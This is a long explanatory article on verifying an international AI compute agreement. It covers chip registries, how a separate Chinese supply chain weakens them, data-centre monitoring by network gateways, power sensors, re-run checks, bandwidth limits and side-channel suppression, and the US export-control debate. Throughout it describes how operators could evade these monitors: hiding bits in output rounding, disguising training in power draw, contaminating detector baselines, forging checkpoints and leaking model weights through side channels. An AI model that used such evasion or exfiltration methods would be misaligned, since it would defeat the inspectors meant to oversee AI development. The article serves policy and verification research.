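If inspectors could not monitor production or prevent smuggling, MIRI would fall back on banning the production of new AI chips. Inspectors would still have to visit the plants to confirm that they had closed or switched to other products. A stricter version would also dismantle the existing chips and the supply chain. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country that wanted to break out of the treaty might then need a decade or more to rebuild, but they prefer to keep the chips because existing AI services are useful.

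### The chip account

For any one country, the registry comes down to a single sum:

**chips missing = chips made + imports − exports − scrap − chips located**

Here is an invented country with a few years of records.

| Entry | Chips |
|---|---|
| Made at home | 1,000,000 |
| Imports | 4,500,000 |
| Exports | −200,000 |
| Scrap | −300,000 |
| Located by inspectors | −4,950,000 |
| **Missing** | **50,000** |

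Suppose inspectors have found 99 percent of the chips that should be in the country, but the figures for production and imports, which total 5.5 million chips, could be wrong by 2 percent in either direction. That is an error of up to 110,000 chips, so the number missing could be anywhere from zero to 160,000. The government may have hidden no chips, or it may have hidden enough for 500 clusters of 320, each able to reach MIRI's limit in 90 days.

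Imports and exports cancel out worldwide, so an inspectorate with TSMC's records could work out the global total without customs data. It would then know that chips were missing, but not which country had them.

A careful factory can count its chips almost perfectly, so most of the error would come from chips sold before the registry existed. These are hard to trace because start-ups go bankrupt and sell their servers, distributors lose track of customers, and broken cards sit in repair shops. Even recent sales can be unclear, since the report of 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong is difficult to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts.

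The growing number of chips is a good reason to start registering them early, and it would be even if China had no chip industry. A 2 percent error on the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 leaves 400,000 unaccounted for. If governments wait until the world has 80 million, the same percentage leaves 1.6 million. However, the problem also shrinks with time, because AI chips typically stay in use for only a few years. A hidden stock from 2025 would be weak and partly broken by the early 2030s, unless its owner could replace it.

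Nuclear inspectors keep a similar account. They take the material a plant had at the start of a period, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with what they measure at the end. They call the difference "material unaccounted for". The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a state to make one bomb. A large reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from spent fuel, may handle 8 tonnes in a year, so a 1 percent measurement error is 80 kilograms, enough for about ten bombs. To compensate, inspectors also use cameras, seals and surprise visits.

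Chips are easier to count than plutonium because they come in whole units, whereas plutonium in a reprocessing plant flows through pipes and sticks to them. But a declaration of past production is harder to check for chips. In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated plutonium only once, and laboratory analysis of samples from its plant indicated that it had done so several times. An inspector cannot learn how many AI chips a fab made last year by swabbing it, and needs production records instead, preferably from someone with no reason to falsify them.

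### Plan A's version of the registry

The AI Futures Project calls its plan "Plan A" because it is a recommendation rather than a forecast. Plan A would let AI companies keep training better models in monitored data centres, under a capability ceiling that the American and Chinese governments raise together, whereas MIRI wants to halt progress. In the scenario, this delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The agreement remains politically unthinkable until 2028 or 2029, so the registry would start with many more chips than exist today.

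Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a plan in which the two governments would order the few companies that design and make AI chips, including Huawei and SMIC on the Chinese side, to supply only licensed customers. Each government would send auditors to the other country's plants. Most existing chips are in data centres too big to hide, and inspectors would trace the rest through the customer records of Nvidia, TSMC and similar companies. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that this would find 98.5 percent of existing chips. Their owners would move them to licensed data centres, called "whitesites", which the other country could audit.

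The 98.5 percent figure is a forecast about a search that nobody has tried. Even if it is right, 300,000 of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would remain untraced. American inspectors would also find Huawei's chips harder to trace than Nvidia's, because a Chinese company holds the customer records. The share of chips they could find in China would therefore depend on Chinese cooperation more than the single percentage implies.

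Plan A can tolerate missing chips that would be a serious violation of MIRI's treaty. The treaty would stop everyone else's progress, so even a hidden cluster of 320 chips could do work that no lawful developer may do. Under Plan A, lawful developers keep advancing with far more computing power, so a hidden project would be decisive only if it overtook them. Plan A estimates that this would take more than a decade with the missing 1.5 percent.

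The plan also has a less definite time limit. Better chips and algorithms may eventually let someone train a dangerous model on the kind of hardware a university owns, and no registry could cover every place with such hardware. Astral Codex Ten gives no date for this but calls for the agreement to have done its work within "a few decades". The agreement could also fail much earlier. In the comments on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, someone who appears to be one of the plan's authors estimated about a 50 percent chance that it would dissolve or seriously degrade before 2040.

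Astral Codex Ten compares Plan A's chip rules to the American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax, in reply to several critics who called them a global surveillance state. Factories, large buyers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections, and a buyer would need permission to resell. Eventually, either government would be able to halt the chips remotely. Phones and laptops would be exempt, at least at first, because a developer would need to link 5 to 10 percent of all those in the world to train one leading model, which would be very hard to keep secret.

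The comparison with medicines is a reasonable way to estimate how much paperwork companies would face, but it is less helpful for judging whether the rules would work between rival countries. An American drug inspector has legal power over the factory and little reason to suspect that the government is helping it cheat. An American chip inspector in Shanghai would have no such power and would have reason to suspect that the Chinese government was helping the factory cheat.

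The United States already requires some of these checks by law. Astral Codex Ten points out that the January 2026 rule on chip sales to China requires sellers to check who their customers are and to prove that those customers check their own customers. Sellers must also vouch for the chips' physical security and have an outside laboratory confirm their performance. But the rule covers only certain chips for China, and very few of those have arrived there.

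### What a second supply chain removes

When a Chinese company buys an Nvidia chip, TSMC has a record of the logic die, a memory maker has a record of the memory, and Nvidia has a record of the sale. If the Chinese government left the chip out of its declaration, inspectors could discover the omission by asking these companies, which are outside China. For a chip that Huawei designs and SMIC makes, with Chinese memory, all the equivalent records are in China.

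| Stage | Who has the record for an Nvidia chip | Who has the record for an all-Chinese chip |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines | ASML and American and Japanese toolmakers | The same companies for imported machines, Chinese toolmakers for the rest |
| Logic die | TSMC | SMIC or another Chinese fab |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix, Samsung or Micron | A Chinese memory maker |
| Packaging | TSMC | A Chinese packaging company |
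| First sale | Nvidia | Huawei or another Chinese designer |

The IAEA routinely compares one plant's reported shipments with another's reported receipts. The comparison is most useful when the two plants are in different countries, because two governments would have to agree to falsify the reports in the same way. In an all-Chinese chip supply chain, one government could tell both the sender and the receiver what to report.

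Replacing imports with home-made chips can make a country's chip account much less accurate. Suppose that foreign suppliers' records establish the invented country's imports to within 0.5 percent, while outsiders can estimate its home production only to within 20 percent. If the country imports 4.5 million chips and makes 1 million, the error is at most about 220,000 chips. If it imports 1 million and makes 4.5 million, the error can reach about 900,000, although the total is the same.

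Huawei shipped an estimated 132,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. If that estimate is uncertain by the usual factor of 1.5, the true number was between 88,000 and 198,000. This uncertainty is small for now compared with the millions of foreign chips that Chinese companies already use, but it recurs every quarter and grows with Chinese output.

Information from toolmakers could partly replace the missing records. The House Select Committee on the CCP, a US congressional committee that studies competition with China's ruling party, found that China is still the largest market for chipmaking equipment. ASML and its American and Japanese counterparts therefore know roughly which machines Chinese fabs have bought. An analyst can use the number and speed of those machines to work out the most wafers a fab could process in a month.

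The number of wafers a fab processes is only a rough guide to how many AI chips it makes. About 60 logic dies as large as the H100's fit on a standard wafer, so a fab that processes 10,000 wafers a month prints about 600,000 dies. That yields 180,000 good dies if 30 percent work and 300,000 if 50 percent do. The machines and the number of wafers are the same in both cases, and foreign toolmakers may have little idea which yield is closer to the truth. The fab could also have used those wafers for phone chips instead.

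To account for all the chips China makes, inspectors would need access to Chinese plants to see the number of wafers started, the test results showing how many dies worked, and the number of chips that left the packaging line. They would also need the sales records of Chinese toolmakers. Otherwise China could equip an undeclared fab with Chinese machines without anyone abroad knowing about it.

American policy on chipmaking tools can both help and hinder verification. Scher and Thiergart argue that export controls can help by concentrating computing power in fewer countries, which reduces the number of governments that have to cooperate. But controls also encourage China to replace foreign suppliers, and verifiers would then lose the records those suppliers keep. The House Select Committee on the CCP complains that gaps in the rules on servicing let Chinese fabs maintain restricted tools.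 Closing those gaps should reduce Chinese output, but fewer foreign engineers would then visit the fabs and know which machines are running.

MIRI's draft treaty would try to slow the growth of second supply chains. Chip sales between members would be presumed approved, but sales of chipmaking equipment would not, because a factory can keep producing for many years. *If Anyone Builds It* warns in particular that a country could join, build up a supply chain and then withdraw. The restriction is sensible, but it would burden China more than the United States, the other main member. Taiwan and the United States already have advanced fabs, while China would need the other members' permission to buy the machines it lacks. Chinese negotiators would probably see the restriction as a continuation of American export controls.

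### What China would need to see

China has had the same problem in reverse from the start. The records that look like independent evidence to Washington come from Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, all close partners of the United States. A Chinese official could reasonably ask whether TSMC would tell Beijing about a secret order from the Pentagon.

The United States also has more chips to trace. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that by the end of 2025 there would be 14.3 million AI accelerators in the United States and 4.6 million in China. If inspectors traced 98.5 percent of the chips in each country, about 215,000 would remain untraced in the United States and 69,000 in China, and the American ones would on average be faster. Tracing the same percentage in both countries would therefore leave China facing a larger hidden stock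 than the United States would face.

China would want its own people, or inspectors it trusts, at TSMC's plants in Taiwan and Arizona, at the memory makers and at the American fabs. Inspections in Taiwan would be the most awkward to arrange, because Beijing claims the island and would not want to sign anything that treats it as a state. The IAEA has worked around a similar difficulty. Although Taiwan is not a member, the agency has inspected its nuclear plants for decades under an arrangement that includes the United States.

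TSMC would also fear for its trade secrets. A Chinese inspector who walked through its fabs might learn things useful to SMIC, and Chinese companies would have similar worries about American visitors. Inspectors could limit this risk by checking what leaves the plant and staying out of the production area. After the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived beside an American one in Magna, Utah. At the gates, they checked vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile. An AI chip fits in a coat pocket, so inspectors at a packaging plant would have to search much more than large vehicles, and they would still need production records to know how many chips to expect.

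## The case for monitoring data centres whoever made their chips

A meter clamped to a data centre's power cable works the same way whether the servers inside use Nvidia or Huawei chips. If inspectors could learn enough from meters and similar devices, verification could still work after the loss of TSMC's records, at least at sites they can enter. Two studies from July 2025 make this case. Baker and colleagues examine how to check a data centre from outside its chips. Harack, Trager and colleagues examine which kinds of AI agreement rival states could verify at all in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

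Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumptions that developers can spread training over many small sites at little cost, that algorithms improve quickly, and that a treaty has to cover even the secret AI work of armies and intelligence agencies. They conclude that, under these assumptions, states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but probably could after about five years of serious effort. One verification scheme would require purpose-built monitoring hardware in data centres, plus a jointly vetted data centre that could check the evidence without exposing either side's secrets. They expect only limited verification of AI in weapons even after five years.

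Baker and colleagues sort the available verification methods into six "layers". Each layer is a set of similar methods that covers all four tasks of verification, so a complete layer could work alone, with the others as backup. One layer uses security features inside the AI chips and depends heavily on who made the chips. Two use equipment outside the chips. One of these uses network taps, and the other combines physical sensors with re-running declared work. The remaining three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every way of cheating they could think of, but they expect a determined state to get around the technical layers until researchers have done much more work on them.

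### Recording the traffic

A network tap copies the data passing along a cable. Chips working together on one model exchange data constantly, so a record of that traffic reveals a lot about the work. Under the RAND proposal, taps would save a random sample of the traffic, and a trusted cluster would compare it with the traffic the declared work should have produced. A match would be evidence that the declared work took place as described and that no other large job ran on the same chips.

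A tap would reveal the most if it were placed between individual chips. Those links carry terabytes a second, often through proprietary connectors, so engineers would have to redesign some of the most advanced hardware in the server to add one. Links between servers are easier to tap because they follow more open standards and carry only about 100 gigabytes a second, which would still fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds. However, less of the work passes through them. Nobody yet knows how to prove from samples of this traffic that a cluster ran the declared program and nothing else.

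*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes moving the tap to the edge of the data centre, where there is far less traffic. Everything entering or leaving would pass through a gateway that computes a hash of the data, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single bit. The inspectors would receive only the hashes, and the operator would keep the data. Later, the inspectors would pick some hashes at random, and the operator would have to send the matching data to a trusted cluster, which would check whether the declared work produces those outputs. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record (1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰).

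An operator could also hide messages in the timing of data packets or in unused fields of their headers. The gateway therefore overwrites those fields and releases packets on a fixed schedule.

The gateway can't rule out secret work inside the data centre, but it makes the results hard to get out. Its main weakness is that an operator could hide data in the text that customers receive. AI chips can round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next, so repeating the same work may give slightly different answers, and inspectors have to tolerate small mismatches. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator could use this tolerance to hide about 0.1 bits in each token, the word or part of a word that a model produces at each step. With 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that adds up to 40 million bits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three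 days.

The remedy is to make the computation exactly repeatable. DeepSeek published software that does this with its V4 model in April 2026, apparently with little loss of speed. If operators also had to record details such as which requests they processed together, inspectors could demand an exact match and this leak would nearly disappear.

Cankaya and colleagues have not built the gateway. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Their software simulation handled 39 million bits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. They cite existing equipment that processes traffic at that higher speed.

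### Power and other physical sensors

Sensors can measure a chip's power use, heat or electromagnetic emissions without relying on anything the operator controls. Inspectors would use the readings to estimate how much computing took place, or to tell what kind it was.

It is hard to estimate how much computing a chip is doing from the power it draws. That power is roughly the energy each operation takes multiplied by the number of operations a second, plus overheads. The meter measures only the total, and the operator can change the energy per operation by using shorter numbers, different data or a lower voltage. The same reading could therefore come from many low-energy operations or fewer high-energy ones.

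Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, work out how much an operator could hide this way. (Baker also led the RAND paper, so this is partly a test of his own proposal.) Leaving overheads aside, the limit is:

**hidden work ≤ h × (highest declared cost − lowest declared cost) ÷ hidden cost**

Here *h* is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses, and each cost is the energy per operation. Suppose the declared work uses half the capacity and could plausibly need anywhere from 1.0 to 1.4 units of energy per operation. The operator runs it at 1.0, but the inspectors have to accept a reading consistent with 1.4. The operator can use the difference for hidden work that needs only 0.5 units per operation. The hidden work can then reach 0.5 × 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4, or 40 percent of the machine's capacity, if the machine has enough free time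 to run it.

On Nvidia's A100 chips, the upper limit on hidden work was 116 percent of capacity, which can exceed 100 percent because the hidden work may use shorter numbers that the chip processes faster. A schedule designed to keep the energy reading unchanged hid work equal to at least 41 percent of capacity, so a power meter alone provides weak evidence. But if inspectors can re-run the declared work under the same operating conditions, they can learn how much energy it actually uses. With the tightest restrictions Kimpson and colleagues considered, the limit then falls to 5.9 percent. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, that would still leave room to hide the work of 5,900 chips, about the size of the smallest projects the RAND scheme is meant to catch.

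Power readings may be more useful for recognising training. In ordinary large-scale training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause about once a second to exchange results, so the whole building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that follows this rhythm even when it drifts, using a meter that takes at least two readings a second. The detector caught at least 96 percent of undisguised training, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

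They then tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. The only one that worked well was varying the amount of work in each step to an extreme degree. It hid the rhythm in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but a full day of monitoring still caught at least 87 percent of the runs. In small experiments, it also took 93 to 267 percent more compute to train an equally good model this way. However, the power readings came from a simulation, and other work with a regular cycle would set off the same alarm.

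Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, attached a coil to the supply cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the chip's current for 23 hours. He trained a detector only on the declared work, so that it would raise an alarm at anything else. When he hid training between periods of ordinary use, the detector caught all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in almost nine hours of declared work.

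This method suits a divided supply chain because inspectors record the declared work on the operator's own chips, so they wouldn't need to own a Huawei chip or know how its power use differs from Nvidia's. But the operator controls the chip during those recordings and could slip some training into them. When training made up about 5 percent of the recordings that set the alarm threshold, the detector missed every instance of one disguise, in which training and ordinary use shared the chip. It also raised no alarms on declared work, so inspectors would have had no sign that it had failed.

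Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recordings and test the detector with disguised training of their own, because the compromised detector still caught nearly all undisguised training. They would also need a recording of every kind of work the operator declares, which could be a long list at a company that runs many models. Kimpson tested one chip with a tiny model of 168 million parameters, and he left out the disguise that had worked best against two earlier detectors. Those detectors had recognised training with 97 and 98 percent accuracy, but one of them caught as little as 43 percent of the training that used this disguise.

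Baker and colleagues expect that small margins of error would require a sensor or tap for every AI chip, which means making and installing millions of them. Installing one per server rack would be much cheaper but less precise.

### Re-running a sample of the work

Power readings become much more informative when inspectors can check what the operator says it ran. During training, developers regularly save the model's state as a checkpoint. The operator would give a trusted cluster its code, data and checkpoints, and the cluster would repeat the training between randomly chosen pairs of checkpoints. If each repeat ends close to the later checkpoint, this supports the claim that the declared code and data produced the model. Inspectors can check a model in use the same way, by repeating a sample of its answers.

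A matching result does not rule out a forged record. The operator could, for example, join two unrelated training runs and present them as one. Only the segment containing the join would fail, and re-running 20 of 1,000 segments would have a 2 percent chance of including it. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest quick tests on every segment, such as looking for sudden jumps in the model's parameters or checking that the model has retained the data it was supposedly just trained on.

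Inspectors could also require the operator to process its training data in a verifiably random order, which defeats forgeries that rely on a carefully chosen order. This doesn't work for some reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own data during training, so the operator can't shuffle it in advance.

Malicious code is a harder problem. A program declared as training a model could instead copy in finished parameters hidden in the "data". An operator could also exaggerate its declared work by listing the same job twice, or by padding a program with calculations that are never performed. The declared work would then appear to fill the available chip time, while the operator used some of it for something else. Baker and colleagues suggest defences against each trick but offer no general proof that they have found them all.

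Re-running is also the outside method that depends most on who made the chips. Different chips round numbers differently, so an exact check of work done on Huawei chips needs either Huawei chips or software that imitates them. One expert told Baker and colleagues that imitating an AI chip in software takes on the order of 10,000 times as much computing. Inspectors could convert the program to run on their own chips, but would then have to accept an approximate match.

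### Limiting what leaves a group of chips

Without seeing any code, inspectors could gather evidence that separate groups of chips are not jointly training one large model. They would limit how fast data can leave each group and measure the rate at every exit. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another but only a slow connection to everything else. A slow connection is enough for a model in use, which sends out text, but a training run spread over several groups has to exchange gradients, the adjustments to the model's parameters, which take up far more space.

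The limit has to be tight. If each chip produces 2,000 tokens a second at 17 bits per token, 128 chips need to send about 4.4 million bits a second. At that rate, sending one set of gradients for a 70-billion-parameter model, which is 1.12 trillion bits at 16 bits per parameter, would take three days. In ordinary training, chips exchange gradients about once a second. But chatbot services often wrap each token in about 200 bytes of formatting. If inspectors allowed for that, the limit would rise to roughly 410 million bits a second, and sending the gradients would take only 45 minutes.

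Forty-five minutes may be too short, because some training methods rarely exchange data, though they are moderately less efficient. The limit also does not restrict what each group does on its own. At the 40 percent utilisation assumed earlier, 128 H100s could perform about 4 × 10²³ FLOP in 90 days. That is below MIRI's proposed ban at 10²⁴ FLOP but 40 times the level at which its treaty would require approval.

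A limit on the cables also fails if data can leave some other way. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) surveys these routes, some of which are surprisingly fast. Researchers have used the radio emissions of ordinary memory chips to send 100,000 bits a second through 15 centimetres of concrete. Others have used special equipment to send 17 million bits a second by ultrasound through a thick steel plate.

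MIRI would try to slow these leaks to a few thousand bits a second, since stopping them completely would be much more expensive. A model with 70 billion parameters, at 8 bits each, takes up 560 billion bits. Moving it at 5,000 bits a second would take about three and a half years, by which time it would probably be obsolete.

The most data a channel can carry depends on its range of frequencies, *B*, and on the strength of the signal compared with the noise, *S/N*:

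**C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)**

Inspectors can block the signal and add noise. To limit a radio channel one billion hertz wide to 1,000 bits a second, they would have to make the signal about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. MIRI's design puts the racks in a sheet-metal enclosure with radio jammers inside, filters the power cables, and lets the cooling water fall through open air so that sound and electrical signals can't travel along it. A plate of tempered glass under each rack shatters if someone drills up through the floor.

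This equipment would cost an estimated $35,000 to $150,000 for eight racks worth about $32 million, or at most 0.5 percent of their value. Guards and inspections would cost more. Taking apart ten racks to look for hidden transmitters could destroy tens of millions of dollars of hardware each time. The design comes from a three-week study, and nobody has built a prototype.

The three-and-a-half-year figure holds only if 5,000 bits a second is the total for the whole site. An eight-rack unit of the kind MIRI describes holds 576 chips, so a data centre with 100,000 chips has about 174 units. If each unit leaked 5,000 bits a second, the whole model would leak in a little over a week. The building therefore also needs a barrier.

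Text is also much smaller than a model. At 5,000 bits a second, an operator could still send out about 25 million tokens a day, roughly the length of 190 novels, so a secret model could do research inside the data centre while the operator sent out its findings. The 70-billion-parameter model itself would fit on a memory stick, at 70 gigabytes, so guards would have to search people at the door.

### Relying on people

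Large AI projects need many people, and any of them might reveal the work. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 names 287 contributors, Meta's on Llama 3 names 529, and Google's on Gemini names 1,254. These lists probably leave out many of the people who built and maintained the data centres.

Baker and colleagues describe how a whistleblower programme could protect employees who report violations. The operator would regularly send staff to a nearby office controlled by the inspectors. Every visit would last the same time, so the employer couldn't tell who had reported something. Each employee would read the part of the employer's declaration about their own work and say whether it is accurate. Someone who knows nothing about a secret project could still reveal it, for example by mentioning that a cluster was busy during a month when the operator declared it idle. The programme could also offer rewards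 or asylum. Interviews would cover similar topics, but the inspectors would look for contradictions between people's accounts, which could appear even when nobody intends to reveal anything.

The United States has a strong legal tradition of whistleblowing. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, awarded whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023. Chinese investigators could also learn much from company filings, court cases and the press. But a secret American project would probably be classified, and an engineer who described it to Chinese inspectors could go to prison unless Congress changed the law.

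American inspectors would probably have a harder time in China. The Chinese government broadened its counter-espionage law in 2023, and Chinese authorities reportedly broke up much of the CIA's informant network between 2010 and 2012. Asylum is less attractive to someone whose parents and children would have to stay behind. But Chinese developers publish detailed papers with long author lists, so inspectors would know whom to ask for and might notice if those people disappeared from view. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and guessed that they were working on a bomb.

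A secret programme can stay hidden for years even if it employs many people. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then built a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands. Western governments suspected something but learned its scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. An AI project hidden for that long would have plenty of time to do what the AI agreement was meant to prevent.

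Baker and colleagues suggest that as AI systems take over more engineering, developers could be required to train them to report violations as well. The operator could try to train this behaviour out, but the people who did so could themselves blow the whistle.

### Preparation and access

Researchers disagree about how much of this monitoring governments could do soon. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as ready to use, though it is labour-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring. Most of the other methods need further development.

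| Method | Access that inspectors need | Estimated preparation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Entry to data centres | Can start at once if governments agree | Scher and Thiergart |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Private contact with staff | Relatively little | Baker and colleagues |
| Bandwidth limits | Entry and continued monitoring, but no code | Minor changes to existing technology | Scher and Thiergart |
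| Gateway at the edge of the site | All outside data links, and stored traffic for checking | A few months for a demonstration device | Cankaya and colleagues |
| Secure processors added to existing AI chips | Physical access to servers | Under two years to design and test one version | Scher and Thiergart |
| Full verification of rules for data centres | Monitoring hardware on site and a jointly vetted data centre | About five years of serious effort | Harack and colleagues |

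Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic than Harack and colleagues about an agreement needed very soon, because they think access can often replace technology. If foreign inspectors could live at a data centre and read the operator's code, they would need few special devices. But they would also see the company's most valuable secrets, and perhaps a government's. Much of the new equipment is meant to let inspectors verify an agreement without seeing those secrets, so how soon verification could begin depends partly on how much both sides are willing to reveal.

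Serious work on this kind of monitoring has barely begun. Baker and colleagues identified $4.1 million in grants for secure add-on processors in 2024, about the price of one of the racks in MIRI's estimate. They expected another $2 million to $10 million for related hardware from a funding round announced in 2025.

### Known sites and hidden ones

These methods plausibly work whoever made the chips, but this is largely untested. The gateway and the bandwidth limits depend on what crosses a boundary, so the make of chip should matter little. Power measurements have to be repeated for each type of chip, and re-running a computation may require the same type of chip that first ran it. Kimpson and his co-authors used Nvidia chips for their measurements, and MIRI designed its enclosure around Nvidia racks. Repeating the current-sensor test on one of Huawei's Ascend chips would be a cheap way to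 find out whether the results carry over.

Hidden sites are a more serious gap, since inspectors can't attach a meter to a building they don't know about. To deal with secret data centres, Baker and colleagues' two layers of outside equipment include tracking chips from the factory onwards and building servers that block forbidden work. But for Chinese-made chips, both would require access to Chinese factories. Without it, inspectors would have to rely mainly on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence, which are probably least reliable in China.

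Monitoring the known sites would still make a hidden one less useful. If gateways and bandwidth limits worked, a company couldn't easily train a model at a declared data centre and send it to a secret one. The secret site would have to do the training itself, which takes more chips than running a finished model. But a company could copy its best model before the monitoring began, or download an open one, and continue training it at the secret site.

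## The American dispute over restricting or selling chips to China

The US government decides which American chips and chipmaking machines China may buy, and it presses its allies to follow. These decisions affect how much of China's computing power a future inspector could trace through TSMC's records, though Washington seldom discusses chip sales in those terms. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study of American options, describes two camps. Tech "hawks" want tighter controls to protect the American lead while AI begins to build its own successors. Tech "doves" expect tighter controls to speed up Chinese self-reliance, and prefer to keep China dependent on American computing power.

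Companies on both sides of the dispute have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips, and Anthropic, the most prominent advocate of restrictions among AI developers, competes with the Chinese labs that would use them.

### The argument for tighter controls

In testimony to a Senate committee for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, David Feith acknowledges that China has excellent engineers, plenty of energy and a government willing to spend (*AI and the American Dream*, 2026). He argues that the United States can do little about those strengths but can withhold computing power. Feith says that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the ratio could reach 17 by 2027.

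He thinks chipmaking tools may matter even more than chips. A finished chip provides computing power until it wears out or becomes outdated, while a lithography machine lets its owner keep making chips and build an industry around them.

The House Select Committee on the CCP cites EUV lithography as proof that such controls can work. The first Trump administration worked with the Dutch government in 2019 to keep EUV machines out of China, and Chinese fabs still cannot make 5-nanometre chips at scale. The committee wants equally broad controls on deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines, the generation before EUV. Current rules bar only some Chinese chipmakers from buying many of these tools. The committee also objects that every H200 sold to China uses memory and packaging capacity that American buyers are competing for.

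The Institute for Progress, or IFP, put numbers on the argument in August 2026. It estimates that the United States has a 50- to 100-fold advantage over China in producing AI computing power, but only a tenfold advantage in the computing power that developers can actually use. Chinese firms narrow the gap by buying H200s, smuggling stronger chips, renting chips abroad and ordering from foreign foundries through intermediaries. (The November rule has since restricted the last two.)

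According to IFP, the tenfold advantage in computing gives American AI models a lead of about eight months in ability. Tighter controls could raise the advantage to well over a hundredfold, which IFP expects would add several months to the lead. IFP also cites an industry estimate that the lead would grow by about seven months if American companies could stop distillation, where Chinese labs train their models on the answers of American models. In the best case, the lead would exceed two years. By these figures, multiplying the computing gap by ten gains roughly as much time as stopping distillation.

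A large enough American lead might make an agreement with China unnecessary for a while. If only companies under American law could train the most advanced models, Congress could set the rules and American courts could enforce them. IFP thinks domestic enforcement may be feasible today without new monitoring technology. Scher and Thiergart of MIRI, who are interested in international agreements, concede that strong export controls could make international verification unnecessary for a time and leave fewer governments to monitor later.

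IFP argues more moderately that a longer lead would give the United States leverage in negotiations and time to manage the risks. It also wants American and Chinese officials to discuss verification, and industry and government to build a data centre whose work outsiders can check. By one optimistic count, barely 50 people in the world work on the technology needed for such checks. IFP proposes a contest in which teams would sign mock agreements about small clusters of AI chips and win prizes for breaking them without getting caught.

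IFP also connects tool controls to the chip count. If the controls ensured that American companies supplied virtually all AI chips, BIS could use those companies' customer records to build a registry. Chinese firms would have few Chinese-made chips to hide, and TSMC's records would remain nearly complete for longer. This is probably the best argument for the controls from an inspector's point of view, but it holds only if they prevent China from building a second supply chain.

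### The argument for continued sales

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, thinks the controls are creating that second supply chain. In May 2025 he told reporters in Taipei that the controls had failed. He said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from about 95 percent at the start of the Biden administration to 50 percent, and that Chinese companies had benefited.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made a related argument two months later, when the administration let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a weaker chip designed for China. He argued that selling American chips in China would deprive Huawei of a huge protected home market, which it could otherwise use to grow and then compete abroad.

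Software strengthens the case for selling chips to China. Most Chinese AI firms still write their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and the House Select Committee on the CCP notes that a dozen Chinese chipmakers offer incompatible alternatives. A company that can keep buying Nvidia chips has little reason to rewrite its programs for Huawei's, but one that can't buy them has to, and may not switch back.

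Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes selling chips to China as a way to, in his words, "bind them into US supply chains", according to Analytics India Magazine. He thinks AI is far too powerful to treat like telecoms equipment. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) reports that he compared H200 sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

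China's dependence on foreign chips, which Huang and Sacks want to preserve, would help inspectors because foreign suppliers would keep records of most Chinese computing power. China would have more computing power, but outsiders would know more precisely how much it had.

Other critics of the controls worry more about safety and conflict than about market share. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the analyst Paul Triolo argues that American policy has blocked an international system for AI safety, because no such system can work without the Chinese government and Chinese companies. He also fears that the controls encourage both governments to believe that whoever builds human-level AI first will gain a decisive advantage. A government that believed this and was falling behind might attack the other side's data centres, and Beijing might move against Taiwan. Triolo proposes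 direct talks and, to build confidence, easing controls on some hardware, such as chips for running finished models.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) doubts that chips will remain a chokepoint, because smugglers get around the rules and developers such as DeepSeek have found ways to do more with less computing power. Chatham House still does not recommend unrestricted sales. It would add limits on the computing power available for training, checks on who uses advanced AI through the cloud, and restrictions on what those users can ask it to do.

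If Chatham House is right about algorithms, chip registries will become less useful too, regardless of which chips the United States sells. A limit on training compute also works only if someone can measure the compute. For now, Chinese companies behave as if chips matter a great deal. They pay smugglers' prices, and DeepSeek has joined a waiting list of more than a year for Chinese chips.

### Whether controls hasten the split

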